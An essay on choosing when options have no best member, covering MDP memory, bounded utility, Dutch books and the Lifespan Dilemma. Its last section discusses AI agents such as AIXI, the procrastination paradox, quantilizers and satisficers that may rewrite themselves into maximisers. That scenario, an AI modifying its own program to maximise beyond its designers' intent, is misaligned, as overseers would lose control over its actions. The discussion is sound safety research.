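| Aim | Information needed in the hardest cases |
|---|---|
| Reach a goal once | Current state |
| Avoid bad states for ever | Current state and a clock |
| Enter bad states only finitely often | Current state and a clock |
| Reach a goal infinitely often | Current state, a clock and one bit |
| Keep the long-run average reward from falling below zero | More than the current state, a clock and any fixed number of bits |

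If each state leads to only finitely many others, the agent doesn't need the clock to avoid bad states or to enter them only finitely often. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) shows that a clock and one bit are also enough for a much wider family of aims, and that randomising doesn't reduce this requirement. The last row comes from *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021), which constructs a process where the agent must copy earlier random events, and the number of possibilities she has to tell apart grows without limit.

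Randomising can replace a clock for some other aims. Suppose an agent names a number n in every period and gets a reward of n/(n + 1). Her score is the highest level that her rewards keep coming arbitrarily close to. She can get the maximum score of 1 by using a clock to count upwards. She can also get it without a clock if, in each period, she tosses a coin until it lands heads and names the number of tosses, because every number then comes up infinitely often. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) proves that whenever an optimal policy exists for the expected value of such a score, one optimal policy needs only a clock and another needs only randomisation.

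Recent work looks for policies that are easier to store. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) studies processes with a counter and policies that behave the same way throughout each interval of counter values. A policy that continues up to state 98 and cashes in from 99 onwards needs only two intervals. For agents with several goals, *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) proves that policies without memory can come as close as we like to any combination of results that other policies achieve.

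Memory can matter more against an opponent. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that a player can stay ε-optimal with a number of memory states that grows only logarithmically with the number of stages, so doubling the length of play adds a fixed number of states. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) identifies an aim for which randomising greatly reduces the memory required, though some is still needed. It remains an open question how well a randomised policy can do with less memory than it needs.

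### The replanning trap

Meacham's Eve and Vallentyne's postponing agent could ruin themselves by switching for ever from one acceptable plan to another. The same can happen in the cash-or-continue process with a ceiling, if the agent makes a new plan in every state, with ε set to 0.01. At state 99 she plans to cash in at 109, at state 100 she plans to cash in at 110, and so on. Each plan is ε-optimal, but she ends up continuing for ever, and that policy isn't ε-optimal for any ε below 1.

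Calculating more precisely doesn't help. An agent who knows the exact value of every state and always takes the highest-valued action will always continue, because continuing is worth 1 and cashing in is worth only n/(n + 1). Kiefer and colleagues point out in their introduction to infinite processes that moving to the state with the highest value works for avoiding bad states, if each state leads to only finitely many others. It doesn't work for reaching a goal, because the agent may never make progress. A stricter tolerance can make things worse. If the agent allows herself a shortfall of only 1/2ⁿ in state n, she can't cash in at state 2 or any later state.

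The courier can fall into the trap without waiting. With a tolerance of 1/8, she plans to take route 4, then route 5, then route 6. She takes route 4, returns to base, forgets the plan and draws up an identical one. She therefore takes route 4 every time and disappears after 16 trips on average. A tolerance that shrank with each trip would save her, but it would ruin the agent who has to cash in.

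Both agents can avoid the trap by sticking to one policy. If the policy is ε-optimal at the start and the agent follows it throughout, her expected reward is by definition within ε of the value. The first agent cashes in at state 99 and gets 0.99. The courier continues to route 5 and then route 6, and keeps returning with probability at least 7/8.

Replanning is harmless if it always produces the same stationary policy. An agent who makes a new decision in each state, but always cashes in when she would lose at most 0.01 by doing so, will stop at 99 without remembering any earlier plan. Ornstein's theorem guarantees that a suitable stationary policy exists for reaching a goal once. No stationary policy works for the courier, so she has to carry some information from one trip to the next, even if only the time.

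The first agent can also keep looking for better policies if she switches only when a new one would gain her more than 0.01. Suppose she first plans to cash in at state 9, for 0.9. When she gets there she may switch to state 50, for about 0.98, and then to state 200, for about 0.995. At state 200 no policy can gain her more than 0.01, so she cashes in. Each switch raises the reward she is heading for by more than 0.01, and no reward exceeds 1, so she will switch fewer than 100 times. If she can't resist smaller gains, she will need to commit in advance to passing them up.

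This rule does not prevent endless switching in the process that pays n. If the agent plans to cash in at state 100, she can gain more than 0.01, or more than a million, by planning to cash in at a later state instead, and the same will be true when she reaches that state. To get any reward, she must at some point keep her current policy, for instance because it meets her target level, even though switching once more would gain her more than that policy is worth.

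## Would a limit on utility remove the problem?

An agent whose rewards have no ceiling might doubt that she cares about them without limit. This doubt can't arise in the number-naming game, because the rewards are utility itself. Suppose instead that naming n gives her n years of happy life. Then we can ask how much utility those years have for her.

Her utility might be bounded. For example, n years might have a utility of n/(n + 1), which is always less than 1. Or each year up to the thousandth might add 1 to her utility, while later years add nothing.

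With bounded utility, she still has no best option, but she has ε-optimal ones, such as 99 if ε is 0.01. If utility levels off, she has infinitely many best options, namely 1,000 and every larger number, but she is indifferent to any gain beyond 1,000. If the man in Fehige's example valued lives this way, he would be as content to save 1,000 people as to save a billion. He can't avoid this by choosing the larger number whenever two options tie, because every number would then be beaten by a larger one again.

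Bounded utility comes close to the same indifference, since going from 1,000 years to a billion adds less than 0.001 utility. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) quote the philosopher Vann McGee's objection that if utility is bounded, there is some future date so distant that we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. They point out that this assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever the future holds.

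### A lottery worth more than any of its prizes

Many decision theorists accept a bound on utility because it gives every lottery a finite expected utility, including the coin-toss lottery from the number-naming game. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises a related argument by the economist Robert Aumann. If utility had no bound, then however small the chance of winning a gamble, some prize would make the gamble better than a long and happy life.

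Russell and Isaacs show how the coin-toss lottery can cost someone money. Lin has a ticket for this lottery, which pays in dollars, and she values every dollar equally. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket in a separate lottery of the same kind. Lin spends $50 on a ride to make the swap, but before they trade she learns that the stranger's ticket has won only $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she turns down the $116. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she was certain to waste the $50.

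Lin breaks the rule that if she would prefer one option whatever she learned, she should already prefer it. This rule is part of orthodox decision theory when there are only finitely many things she might learn, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the same reasons support it when there are infinitely many.

They also show that the rule doesn't require bounded utility. It excludes any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. An agent who values n years at n units breaks the rule, because 1, 2, 4, 8 years and so on form such a sequence. But Maggie, who prefers any chance of visiting the aquarium to a certain visit to the park, can follow it. The aquarium is infinitely better for her than the park, so ordinary numbers can't represent her preferences, but she has no endless sequence of prospects that keep doubling in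 value. The argument therefore counts against endless doubling, not against infinite value. Following the rule doesn't guarantee a best option either, since an agent who values n years at n/(n + 1) follows it but always prefers more years.

Russell and Isaacs find most other arguments for a bound weak. A bound makes the mathematics easier, but that isn't evidence about what a rational person may want. They also distrust the intuition that no tiny chance of a huge reward can be worth much, because people judge large quantities badly. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

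### The airtight Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. McGee constructed one that works on agents with unbounded utility, even if their probabilities are faultless. Arntzenius and colleagues retell it as "Trouble in St. Petersburg". Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill Gates, who values every dollar equally, infinitely many bets on when that will happen.

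| Bet | Bill loses | Bill gains | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

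Each later loss is $2 more than double the previous loss, and each later gain is $3 more than double the previous gain. Every bet is favourable, so Bill takes them all. If tails first comes on toss 3, he wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4, and all the other bets are void. Whenever tails first comes, he loses $1 more on the next bet than he has just won. If it never comes, he loses $1 on bet 1. Bill therefore loses $1 whatever happens, so Ivan can collect it without tossing the coin.

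The first n bets are worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars on average, so each extra bet adds value, but the whole infinite set is worth −$1. This is a jump at infinity like the one in Satan's apple. If Bill stopped after ten bets, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and would lose $1 about 99.8 per cent of the time. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* sets out McGee's original version, in which each bet is worth one unit on average, so the first n bets are worth n and their value has no upper limit.

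A limit on utility solves this puzzle. Suppose Bill cares about winnings only up to $1,000. He should then take the first eight bets and refuse the rest. The ninth could win him $1,533, but he would value that at only $1,000, so taking the bet would leave him about $1.04 worse off on average. A bound that utility approaches but never reaches can work too. If Bill's utility has both an upper and a lower bound, bets far down the list make almost no difference to his expected utility, because they matter only after a long run of heads. This removes the jump, so by the theorem about compact menus, some set of bets is best.

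A limit on utility does not solve Satan's apple, because Eve's utility already lies between −10 and 1. Her problem comes from the penalty for taking infinitely many pieces, not from rare and enormous prizes.

Lopez-Wild would restrict the bets instead of the utilities. If no combination of bets, however many, can win or lose more than some fixed amount, the average value of the whole series is the limit of the average values of its finite parts. The series then can't look better at each step and end in a certain loss. This limit is sensible for a casino, which has limited cash, but it doesn't help someone who faces Ivan's offers.

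### Is a bound too easy a way out?

Arntzenius and colleagues call banning unbounded utility a "craven line of retreat", partly because a similar loss can arise among people whose utilities are all bounded. Bet 2 could be divided among four people, so that each risks $1 to win $2.25, and every later bet could be divided in the same way. Each person would then have a favourable bet with small stakes, but the group would be certain to lose a dollar to Ivan.

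They also think that some reasonable people have unbounded utility. Methuselah says he would choose any chance of extra life, however small, over a guaranteed dollar if it offered enough extra years. If the chance is one in a million, those years must be worth more than a million times as much to him as the dollar. Since the chance can always be smaller, there is no limit to how much extra years can be worth to him. His preferences seem coherent, and Russell and Isaacs, whose argument counts against such preferences, admit that they don't know what to think.

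Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, rejects a bound on utility in the discussion of his post *Trust in Bayes*, because an agent whose utility has a ceiling can still postpone her reward for ever, as in the cash-or-continue process. A commenter replies that bounded utility would be enough if the agent also demanded a minimum payment for each delay. That is true, but then the minimum payment stops her, not the bound, just as the fee for each upgrade did. Yudkowsky's own answer to McGee is to take a large finite number of the bets and accept that no number is best.

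### Trading probability for years

In 2009 Yudkowsky devised a case in which unbounded utility leads an agent to give up almost all her chance of survival. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes an agent who will probably live for 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ years. She can exchange this for near-certain death and a tiny chance, such as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, of living unimaginably longer. Most people would refuse. But if the exchange is divided into many small trades, each of which slightly lowers her chance of survival and offers a vastly longer life, she may find every trade attractive.

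*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a version with exact numbers. You are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, your ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

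Each trade multiplies your expected years by 9.99. If you value every year equally and the devil never runs out of offers, each ticket is better than the last, without end. If your utility for n years is n/(n + 1), you should stop after the third trade, when you have a 99.7 per cent chance of 1,000 years. That ticket is worth about 0.996007. After another 0.1 per cent cut in the probability, a ticket for any finite number of years would be worth less than 0.996006. You should stop at the same ticket if your utility levels off at 1,000 years. Bounded utility therefore gives you a best option here, because each longer life comes with a lower probability, but it can't do so in the number-naming game, where you give up nothing by naming a larger number.

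### Timid, reckless or cyclic

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good such gambles are must accept one of three unwelcome results: timidity, recklessness, or betterness that is not transitive. A timid theory sometimes lets us refuse a slightly smaller chance of a better prize, however much better the prize is. If a theory is not timid, we can start with a certain prize and repeatedly give up a little probability for a better prize, improving the gamble each time, until the chance of winning is as small as we like. If betterness is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain prize, which makes the theory reckless.

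A limit on utility makes a theory timid, which can be hard to defend when the prizes are other people's lives. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An improved machine is just as likely to work, but when it does, it has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving only 999. Each further improvement multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. All these improvements look worth making. But if saving n people has utility n/(n + 1), we should refuse to raise the larger number from 100 million to a billion, because the smaller number would fall from 995 to 994.

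Timidity can also make our choices depend strangely on distant events. If value is bounded and many people in other galaxies have already lived well, helping anyone here may add little value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Its citizens might do better to choose an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real than one that helps everyone if it isn't, because extra benefits hardly count in a world with a good history.

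Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a gamble like Lin's ticket, which is worth more than each of its prizes, can arise under any reckless theory that keeps transitivity and one very plausible principle. The principle is that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Under similar assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. A civilisation that reasoned this way might keep spending its resources on a search for infinite value, even if it was almost sure that none existed and could have built a utopia instead.

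If we reject transitivity, we can approve of every trade and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. But if we also think the last ticket is worse, as most people would, the 50,001 tickets form a cycle. The devil could then charge for one more swap, back to the original year, and start again. Choosing from the top cycle wouldn't help, since it contains every ticket, including the one that almost never works. Rejecting transitivity therefore replaces the problem of endless improvement with the older problem of cyclic betterness. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to reject it, but they think their arguments could reasonably make someone more confident in doing so.

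### Ranking without a limit

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post prompted by the paradox, argues that formal decision theory fails when values are huge and that we can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. That would permit someone to stop trading with the devil, but it doesn't determine which ticket she should stop at.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) had already proposed replacing expected value with stochastic dominance, partly to deal with tiny chances of astronomical rewards. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Taken by themselves, none of the devil's tickets dominates another, because a later ticket offers more years but a smaller chance of getting any. Every ticket is maximal, so the principle permits stopping at any of them,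 even the last. The principle also counts as timid under Beckstead and Thomas's definition, which requires only that the safer ticket isn't worse.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, considers it "premature" to bound utility to avoid infinite sums, since this changes how we rank even finite options. We could no longer say, for example, that an extra happy life adds the same value however many others exist. Ord instead measures infinite totals with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many infinite ones. The coin-toss lottery then has a definite infinite value, and doubling its prizes gives a larger one. But the agent can always double them again, so she still has no best lottery. Russell and Isaacs had earlier raised a difficulty for any theory that assigns the lottery an infinite value. An outcome certain to have that value would be better than every prize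 in the lottery, and therefore better than the lottery itself.

### A finding about value or a device?

Someone might discover that her utility has a limit. She might expect to run out of things worth doing after a few thousand years, so that further years would add less and less. The limit would then explain choices she already thought reasonable, such as refusing the devil's fourth trade. A limit on the value of rescuing people is harder to believe in, because being rescued matters as much to the billionth person as to the first.

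She could instead say that value grows without limit but her utility doesn't, because she is averse to risk. Beckstead and Thomas show how extreme this aversion would have to be. Suppose a coin toss will give her either 10¹⁰ years of happiness, which already brings her utility very close to its limit, or an hour of misery. She might then refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so made the possible misery one second longer.

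If she rejects choices like these and accepts a limit only because she would otherwise have no best option, she is using the limit to make choice possible. That seems to be the case in most of these puzzles. Bounded utility works against Ivan and the devil but doesn't give her a best number. Levelling-off utility does, but only because she stops caring about larger numbers.

Even good evidence that value is bounded might not protect her from recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if she is unsure which theory of value is true and maximises expected utility across the theories, her overall utility may be a weighted sum of theirs. If she gives 99 per cent of the weight to a theory on which utility is n/(n + 1) and 1 per cent to one on which it is n, the sum still grows without limit as n increases. Her overall utility then stays bounded only if she is certain of the limit or chooses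 to act as though she were.

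## How should an artificial agent search options that have no best member?

If an agent's utility has no limit, something else must make it stop searching. AI researchers ran into this problem when they described ideal agents with unlimited computing power, because some of these agents never collect any reward.

### Working for ever towards a holiday

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer can run. AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights, though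 others may do better in a particular environment.

The total reward depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives an example much like the cash-or-continue process. An agent is rewarded only once, when it switches from one action to another, and switching in cycle k earns (k − 1)/k. An agent that will run for 100 cycles should switch in the last one, for a reward of 0.99. The longer the agent will run, the later it should switch. An agent that applies this reasoning to an infinite lifetime never switches and gets nothing.

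Hutter had already told a more elaborate story in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and he repeated it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. An agent earns l days of holiday by first working for √l days in a row, so 10 days of work earn 100 days off. Only the days off are worth anything. An agent that will exist for 110 days does best to work for the first 10 and rest for the other 100. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would give it holidays only about two thirds of the time. An agent that will exist for 10,100 days should work for the first 100. As the lifetime grows, the first holiday moves further away, and an immortal agent works for ever, despite Hutter's heading for the passage, "Immortal agents are lazy".

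The agent fails even if it knows the rule about holidays from the start. Giving it a very long finite lifetime hardly helps in practice. Hutter suggests that the exact lifetime may not matter much if it is long enough, and mentions 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ cycles as a possibility. With that lifetime, the agent would work for about 2³²⁷⁶⁸ days before its first holiday. This is the best plan for an agent that will last that long, but anyone who switched it off before that holiday would get nothing from it.

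### How far ahead should the agent look?

Chess programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, but here that approach can lead to the replanning trap again. Suppose Hutter's switching agent looks at only the current cycle and the next. In cycle 10 it can switch immediately for 9/10 or wait one cycle for 10/11, so it plans to switch in cycle 11. In cycle 11 it plans to switch in cycle 12, and it never switches. A growing window doesn't help. If the agent looks ahead to cycle k² from cycle k, then in cycle 10 it plans to switch in cycle 100, and in cycle 100 it plans to switch in cycle 10,000. Hutter warns in a footnote to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a horizon of this kind can lead to very poor performance.

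Artificial agents can also fall into this trap. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a simulated agent that could take a small reward at once or travel to a larger one. Under one setting of hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the weight of a reward steeply at first and then more slowly as its delay grows, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then leave, so it never left. With geometric discounting, which uses a constant discount factor, it always kept to its plans.

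But an agent can fall into the trap by combining goals that each have a consistent discount rate. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), an agent values both work and play, and discounts future play more heavily than future work. Its favourite plan is to play today and work every day after that. If it decides afresh each morning, it plays every day, which is the outcome it likes least. This agent does have a best plan, and to follow it, the agent only needs to remember that it has already had its day of play.

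With geometric discounting, the switching agent eventually switches. If each cycle of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1 per cent, its best choice is to switch in cycle 10 or 11. But someone has to choose the discount factor, as with the cake that never goes stale. Hutter also considers a discount that doesn't require choosing a time scale, in which the reward in cycle k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). At every age k, half of the remaining weight falls within the next k cycles, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter compares this with people, who seldom seem to plan for more years than they have already lived. This agent never changes its mind, but it looks only a short way ahead at first, so it switches in cycle 2 for a reward of only one half.

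Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use ε-optimality where a best action exists but the agent can't identify it. They discount future rewards, which removes the endless postponement, but a program still can't calculate AIXI's choices exactly. It can only improve its estimates of what each action is worth, and if two actions are equally good, their estimated ranking may keep changing. They show that if the agent may fall short of the best value by a small ε, a program exists that eventually settles on an acceptable action, though it may never be able to tell that it has settled.

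### Trusting a successor to press the button

AIXI assumes that it will choose well in the future. An agent that can rewrite its own program has to check this, because it may replace itself with one that chooses badly. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that changes its plans only when it can prove that the change does no harm. Such an agent can put off an important task forever, which the paper calls the procrastination paradox. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a version of it earlier.

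The agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program. By default it presses. It does nothing only if it can prove that this is at least as good as pressing. It reasons as follows:

1. If I do nothing now, my next version will either press the button or do nothing.
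2. If it presses the button, I have what I want.
3. If it does nothing, it must have proved that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing.
4. Whatever my next version proves is true, so in that case too the button will be pressed eventually.
5. Doing nothing now is therefore as good as pressing.

The agent does nothing. At the next step it goes through the same proof and again does nothing, so nobody ever presses the button.

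The mistake is in step 4, where the agent trusts a successor that uses the same rules of proof. In doing so, it assumes that its own rules never prove anything false, including a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A system that includes this assumption is therefore inconsistent and can prove anything.

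A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a forum post about another version of the puzzle, gives a simpler diagnosis. Each agent's confidence that the button will be pressed depends on the next agent's, and the chain never reaches an agent that presses it. If there were a last step, the agent at that step would have to press the button, and the earlier agents would be right to rely on this. The post itself replaces proofs with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly predicts what programs will do, even when those programs can consult it. The only prediction consistent with the agents' rule is that some agent will press the button, yet each individual agent can do nothing without contradicting that prediction.

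Unlike in Hutter's examples, the agent in this paradox has a best option. Pressing the button now would give it everything it wants, but it overlooks this. Both cases involve a jump in value at infinity. Here, pressing at step 10 or step 10 billion is worth 1, and never pressing is worth 0.

### Can an agent trust itself less?

If the agent drops the assumption that its successors' proofs are true, it presses the button. But then it can't approve even obviously safe changes to its own program, because it can't rely on the new version's reasoning. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. One is to give the first version a strong set of axioms, its successor a slightly weaker set that the first can prove trustworthy, and so on. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites this way,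 which limits how long it can put off pressing the button.

The other solution allows an endless series of rewrites, but each version trusts its successors only about claims that something holds at every time, where a computer could check each time separately, such as "the AI never destroys the world". The claim that somebody will eventually press the button isn't of this kind, because however long we have waited, someone might still press it tomorrow. If the agent discounts the future, it can put its goal into a form that the solution covers. A press in the distant future is then worth almost nothing, so the agent can't justify waiting just by proving that one will come.

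For the version with an oracle, Benja Fallenstein similarly suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions make little difference to utility. A commenter doubted that our values meet this requirement, since few people would think a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a very long time and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts for ever. Another commenter found it hard to take the paradox seriously because real agents don't have infinitely many successors.

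That is a fair objection to the exact result. With a deadline, rational agents may still delay, but not forever. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, by Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, studies groups of agents that must together perform a fixed number of actions within a fixed time. Each agent wants the group to finish but would rather leave the work to others, and an agent that can't predict what the others will do tends to put off its share. If three actions are still needed and ten steps remain, it can wait until three steps remain and still do all the work itself. In practice, something may go wrong in those last steps.

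### Would a satisficing agent stay one?

A designer might try to prevent endless searching by building an agent that settles for a good enough result. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that such an agent may stop settling if it can change its own program. His satisficer accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to a certain level. If it replaced itself with a maximiser of the same utility, it could expect at least as much utility as before, since a maximiser never passes up a gain. Becoming a maximiser is therefore a simple way to reach the target, and the satisficer's goal gives it no reason not to.

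A commenter on the post, BruceyB, gives an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet her target. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expectation to 9. Another commenter replies that Sally needn't become a maximiser if she chooses a whole strategy before the toss and sticks to it. Vallentyne asks the same of an agent who keeps postponing.

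Armstrong's argument assumes that a maximiser would do at least as well as a satisficer. This is true on the game show, but it can be false when no option is best. In Hutter's switching problem, a satisficer that wants 0.9 can switch in cycle 10 and get it. If it turned itself into an agent that always waits for more, it would get nothing, so it has a good reason not to. But the worry behind the argument remains. If the danger is an agent that does too much, a minimum requirement doesn't prevent it, because the satisficer could still give itself a target of 0.999999, or 10¹⁰⁰ in the number-naming game, and meet its original target.

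Another objection is that an agent that wants an expected 9 paperclips is content with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because that is 10 on average. A commenter suggests that a satisficer should count each outcome as worth no more than 9. It would then refuse this gamble and have good reason not to hand control to a paperclip maximiser, which would accept it. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. The agent still has to choose among all the options that reach 9, and its designer may care a lot about which one it takes.

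### Aiming at a target from both sides

Adding an upper limit to the lower one would rule out some of the excess. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces agents whose simplest goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. In the number-naming game, an agent with a target of 50 can name 50, or toss a coin between 1 and 99. If it turned itself into something that named vastly larger numbers, it would miss the target, so it would not become a maximiser in the way Armstrong describes. It can also choose despite the endless supply of larger numbers, because it needs only options on either side of 50.

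But a one in a billion chance of naming 50 billion, with 0 otherwise, would also average 50. The target alone doesn't rule this out, so such agents need further rules for choosing among the ways to hit it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), from Jobst Heitzig's research group, uses rules concerning performance and safety. Its agent has a model of its task as a Markov decision process and can pursue several quantities at once. The agent is given a set of acceptable combinations of these quantities and keeps their expected totals inside that set, without ever merging them into a single score.

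Since it doesn't need an overall score, this kind of agent can also handle a cycle. The tenant could tell it to find a flat with a rent of at most £1,200, at least 40 square metres and a commute of no more than an hour. None of her three flats qualifies, because flat A is too far away, flat B is too small and flat C costs too much. But a coin toss between A and C satisfies the instruction, with an average rent of £1,100, an average size of 52.5 square metres and an average commute of 57.5 minutes. That might be a sensible solution for someone who moves house every month, but someone who moves only once is guaranteed a flat that breaks one of her limits.

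### Sampling from the top of a distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does not use a target. Her abstract, reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only money, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives this definition and the conditions under which the method works.

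Suppose the actions are naming 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the base distribution gives n a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, as if someone tossed a coin until it landed heads and named the number of tosses. The chance of naming 4 or more is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/8. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 therefore chooses among the numbers from 4 upwards, and each is eight times as likely as in the base distribution.

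| Number named | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 7/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| 7 or more | 1/64 | 1/8 |

The numbers the quantilizer names average 5, while the base distribution averages 2. No number is best, but there is always a top eighth to choose from, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the utilities are. The quantilizer needs a ranking without cycles, though, and the three flats have no top third because their ranking is a cycle.

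The quantilizer also limits harm that its utility function leaves out. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. Suppose naming exactly 10 causes a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, and the agent hasn't been told. The base distribution names 10 once in 1,024 times, for an expected loss of about 1 unit. The quantilizer names it 8 times in 1,024, for an expected loss of about 8. A maximiser that could name any number up to 10 would cause the disaster every time.

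The bound assumes that harms can't be negative, so a benefit from one action can't hide the damage from another. It is reassuring only if the base distribution is fairly safe. Carey explains that a teacher who writes down a goal may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't forget the ones she often commits herself. The bound also covers only a single choice. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each from the top eighth, a sequence of ten actions can become 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as likely. To keep the original bound, the agent has to quantilize once over whole plans.

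The designer still has to choose q. Each time she halves it, the quantilizer's average number rises by 1, so a smaller q always looks better, just as a larger number does. But the bound on expected harm also doubles. Suppose the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 units and she wants the best guaranteed result. She should stop halving at q = 1/1,024, because the next halving would add more than 1 unit to the bound. At that q, the agent names 12 on average and its expected harm is at most about 1 unit. She can find this stopping point only because she could estimate how much harm the base distribution does. LessWrong's page on *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

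### Too many arms to try

The agents discussed so far knew what each option was worth. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines or "one-armed bandits", an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and learns about an arm's average payoff only by pulling it. A popular method, Thompson sampling, chooses each arm with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one.

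Suppose each arm gives a fixed reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals it. With infinitely many arms, there is no best arm for Thompson sampling to look for. With a million arms there is a best one, but the method does little better. After 1,000 pulls, the agent will typically have found an arm with a reward of about 0.999. But at least one of the 999,000 untried arms almost certainly has a higher reward, so the agent keeps trying new arms, which give 0.5 on average.

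Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, propose that the agent should look for an arm that is nearly the best and takes much less information to find. They apply their method, satisficing Thompson sampling, to several kinds of problems, including ones with infinitely many arms. They bound its expected discounted regret, the amount by which the agent's rewards fall short, with later shortfalls counting for less. They show that its advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large. An earlier version, *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), connects the idea with lossy data compression, where a slightly inaccurate copy of a picture can take up far less space than a perfect one.

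An agent that discounts future payoffs has a best rule for searching the arms, even though no arm is best. When one pull reveals an arm's payoff, an agent with a discount factor of β should keep the first arm that pays at least 1/(1 + √(1 − β)). If β is 0.99, this threshold is about 0.91, and the agent will try 11 arms on average. If β is 0.9999, the threshold is about 0.99, and the agent will try 101 arms on average.

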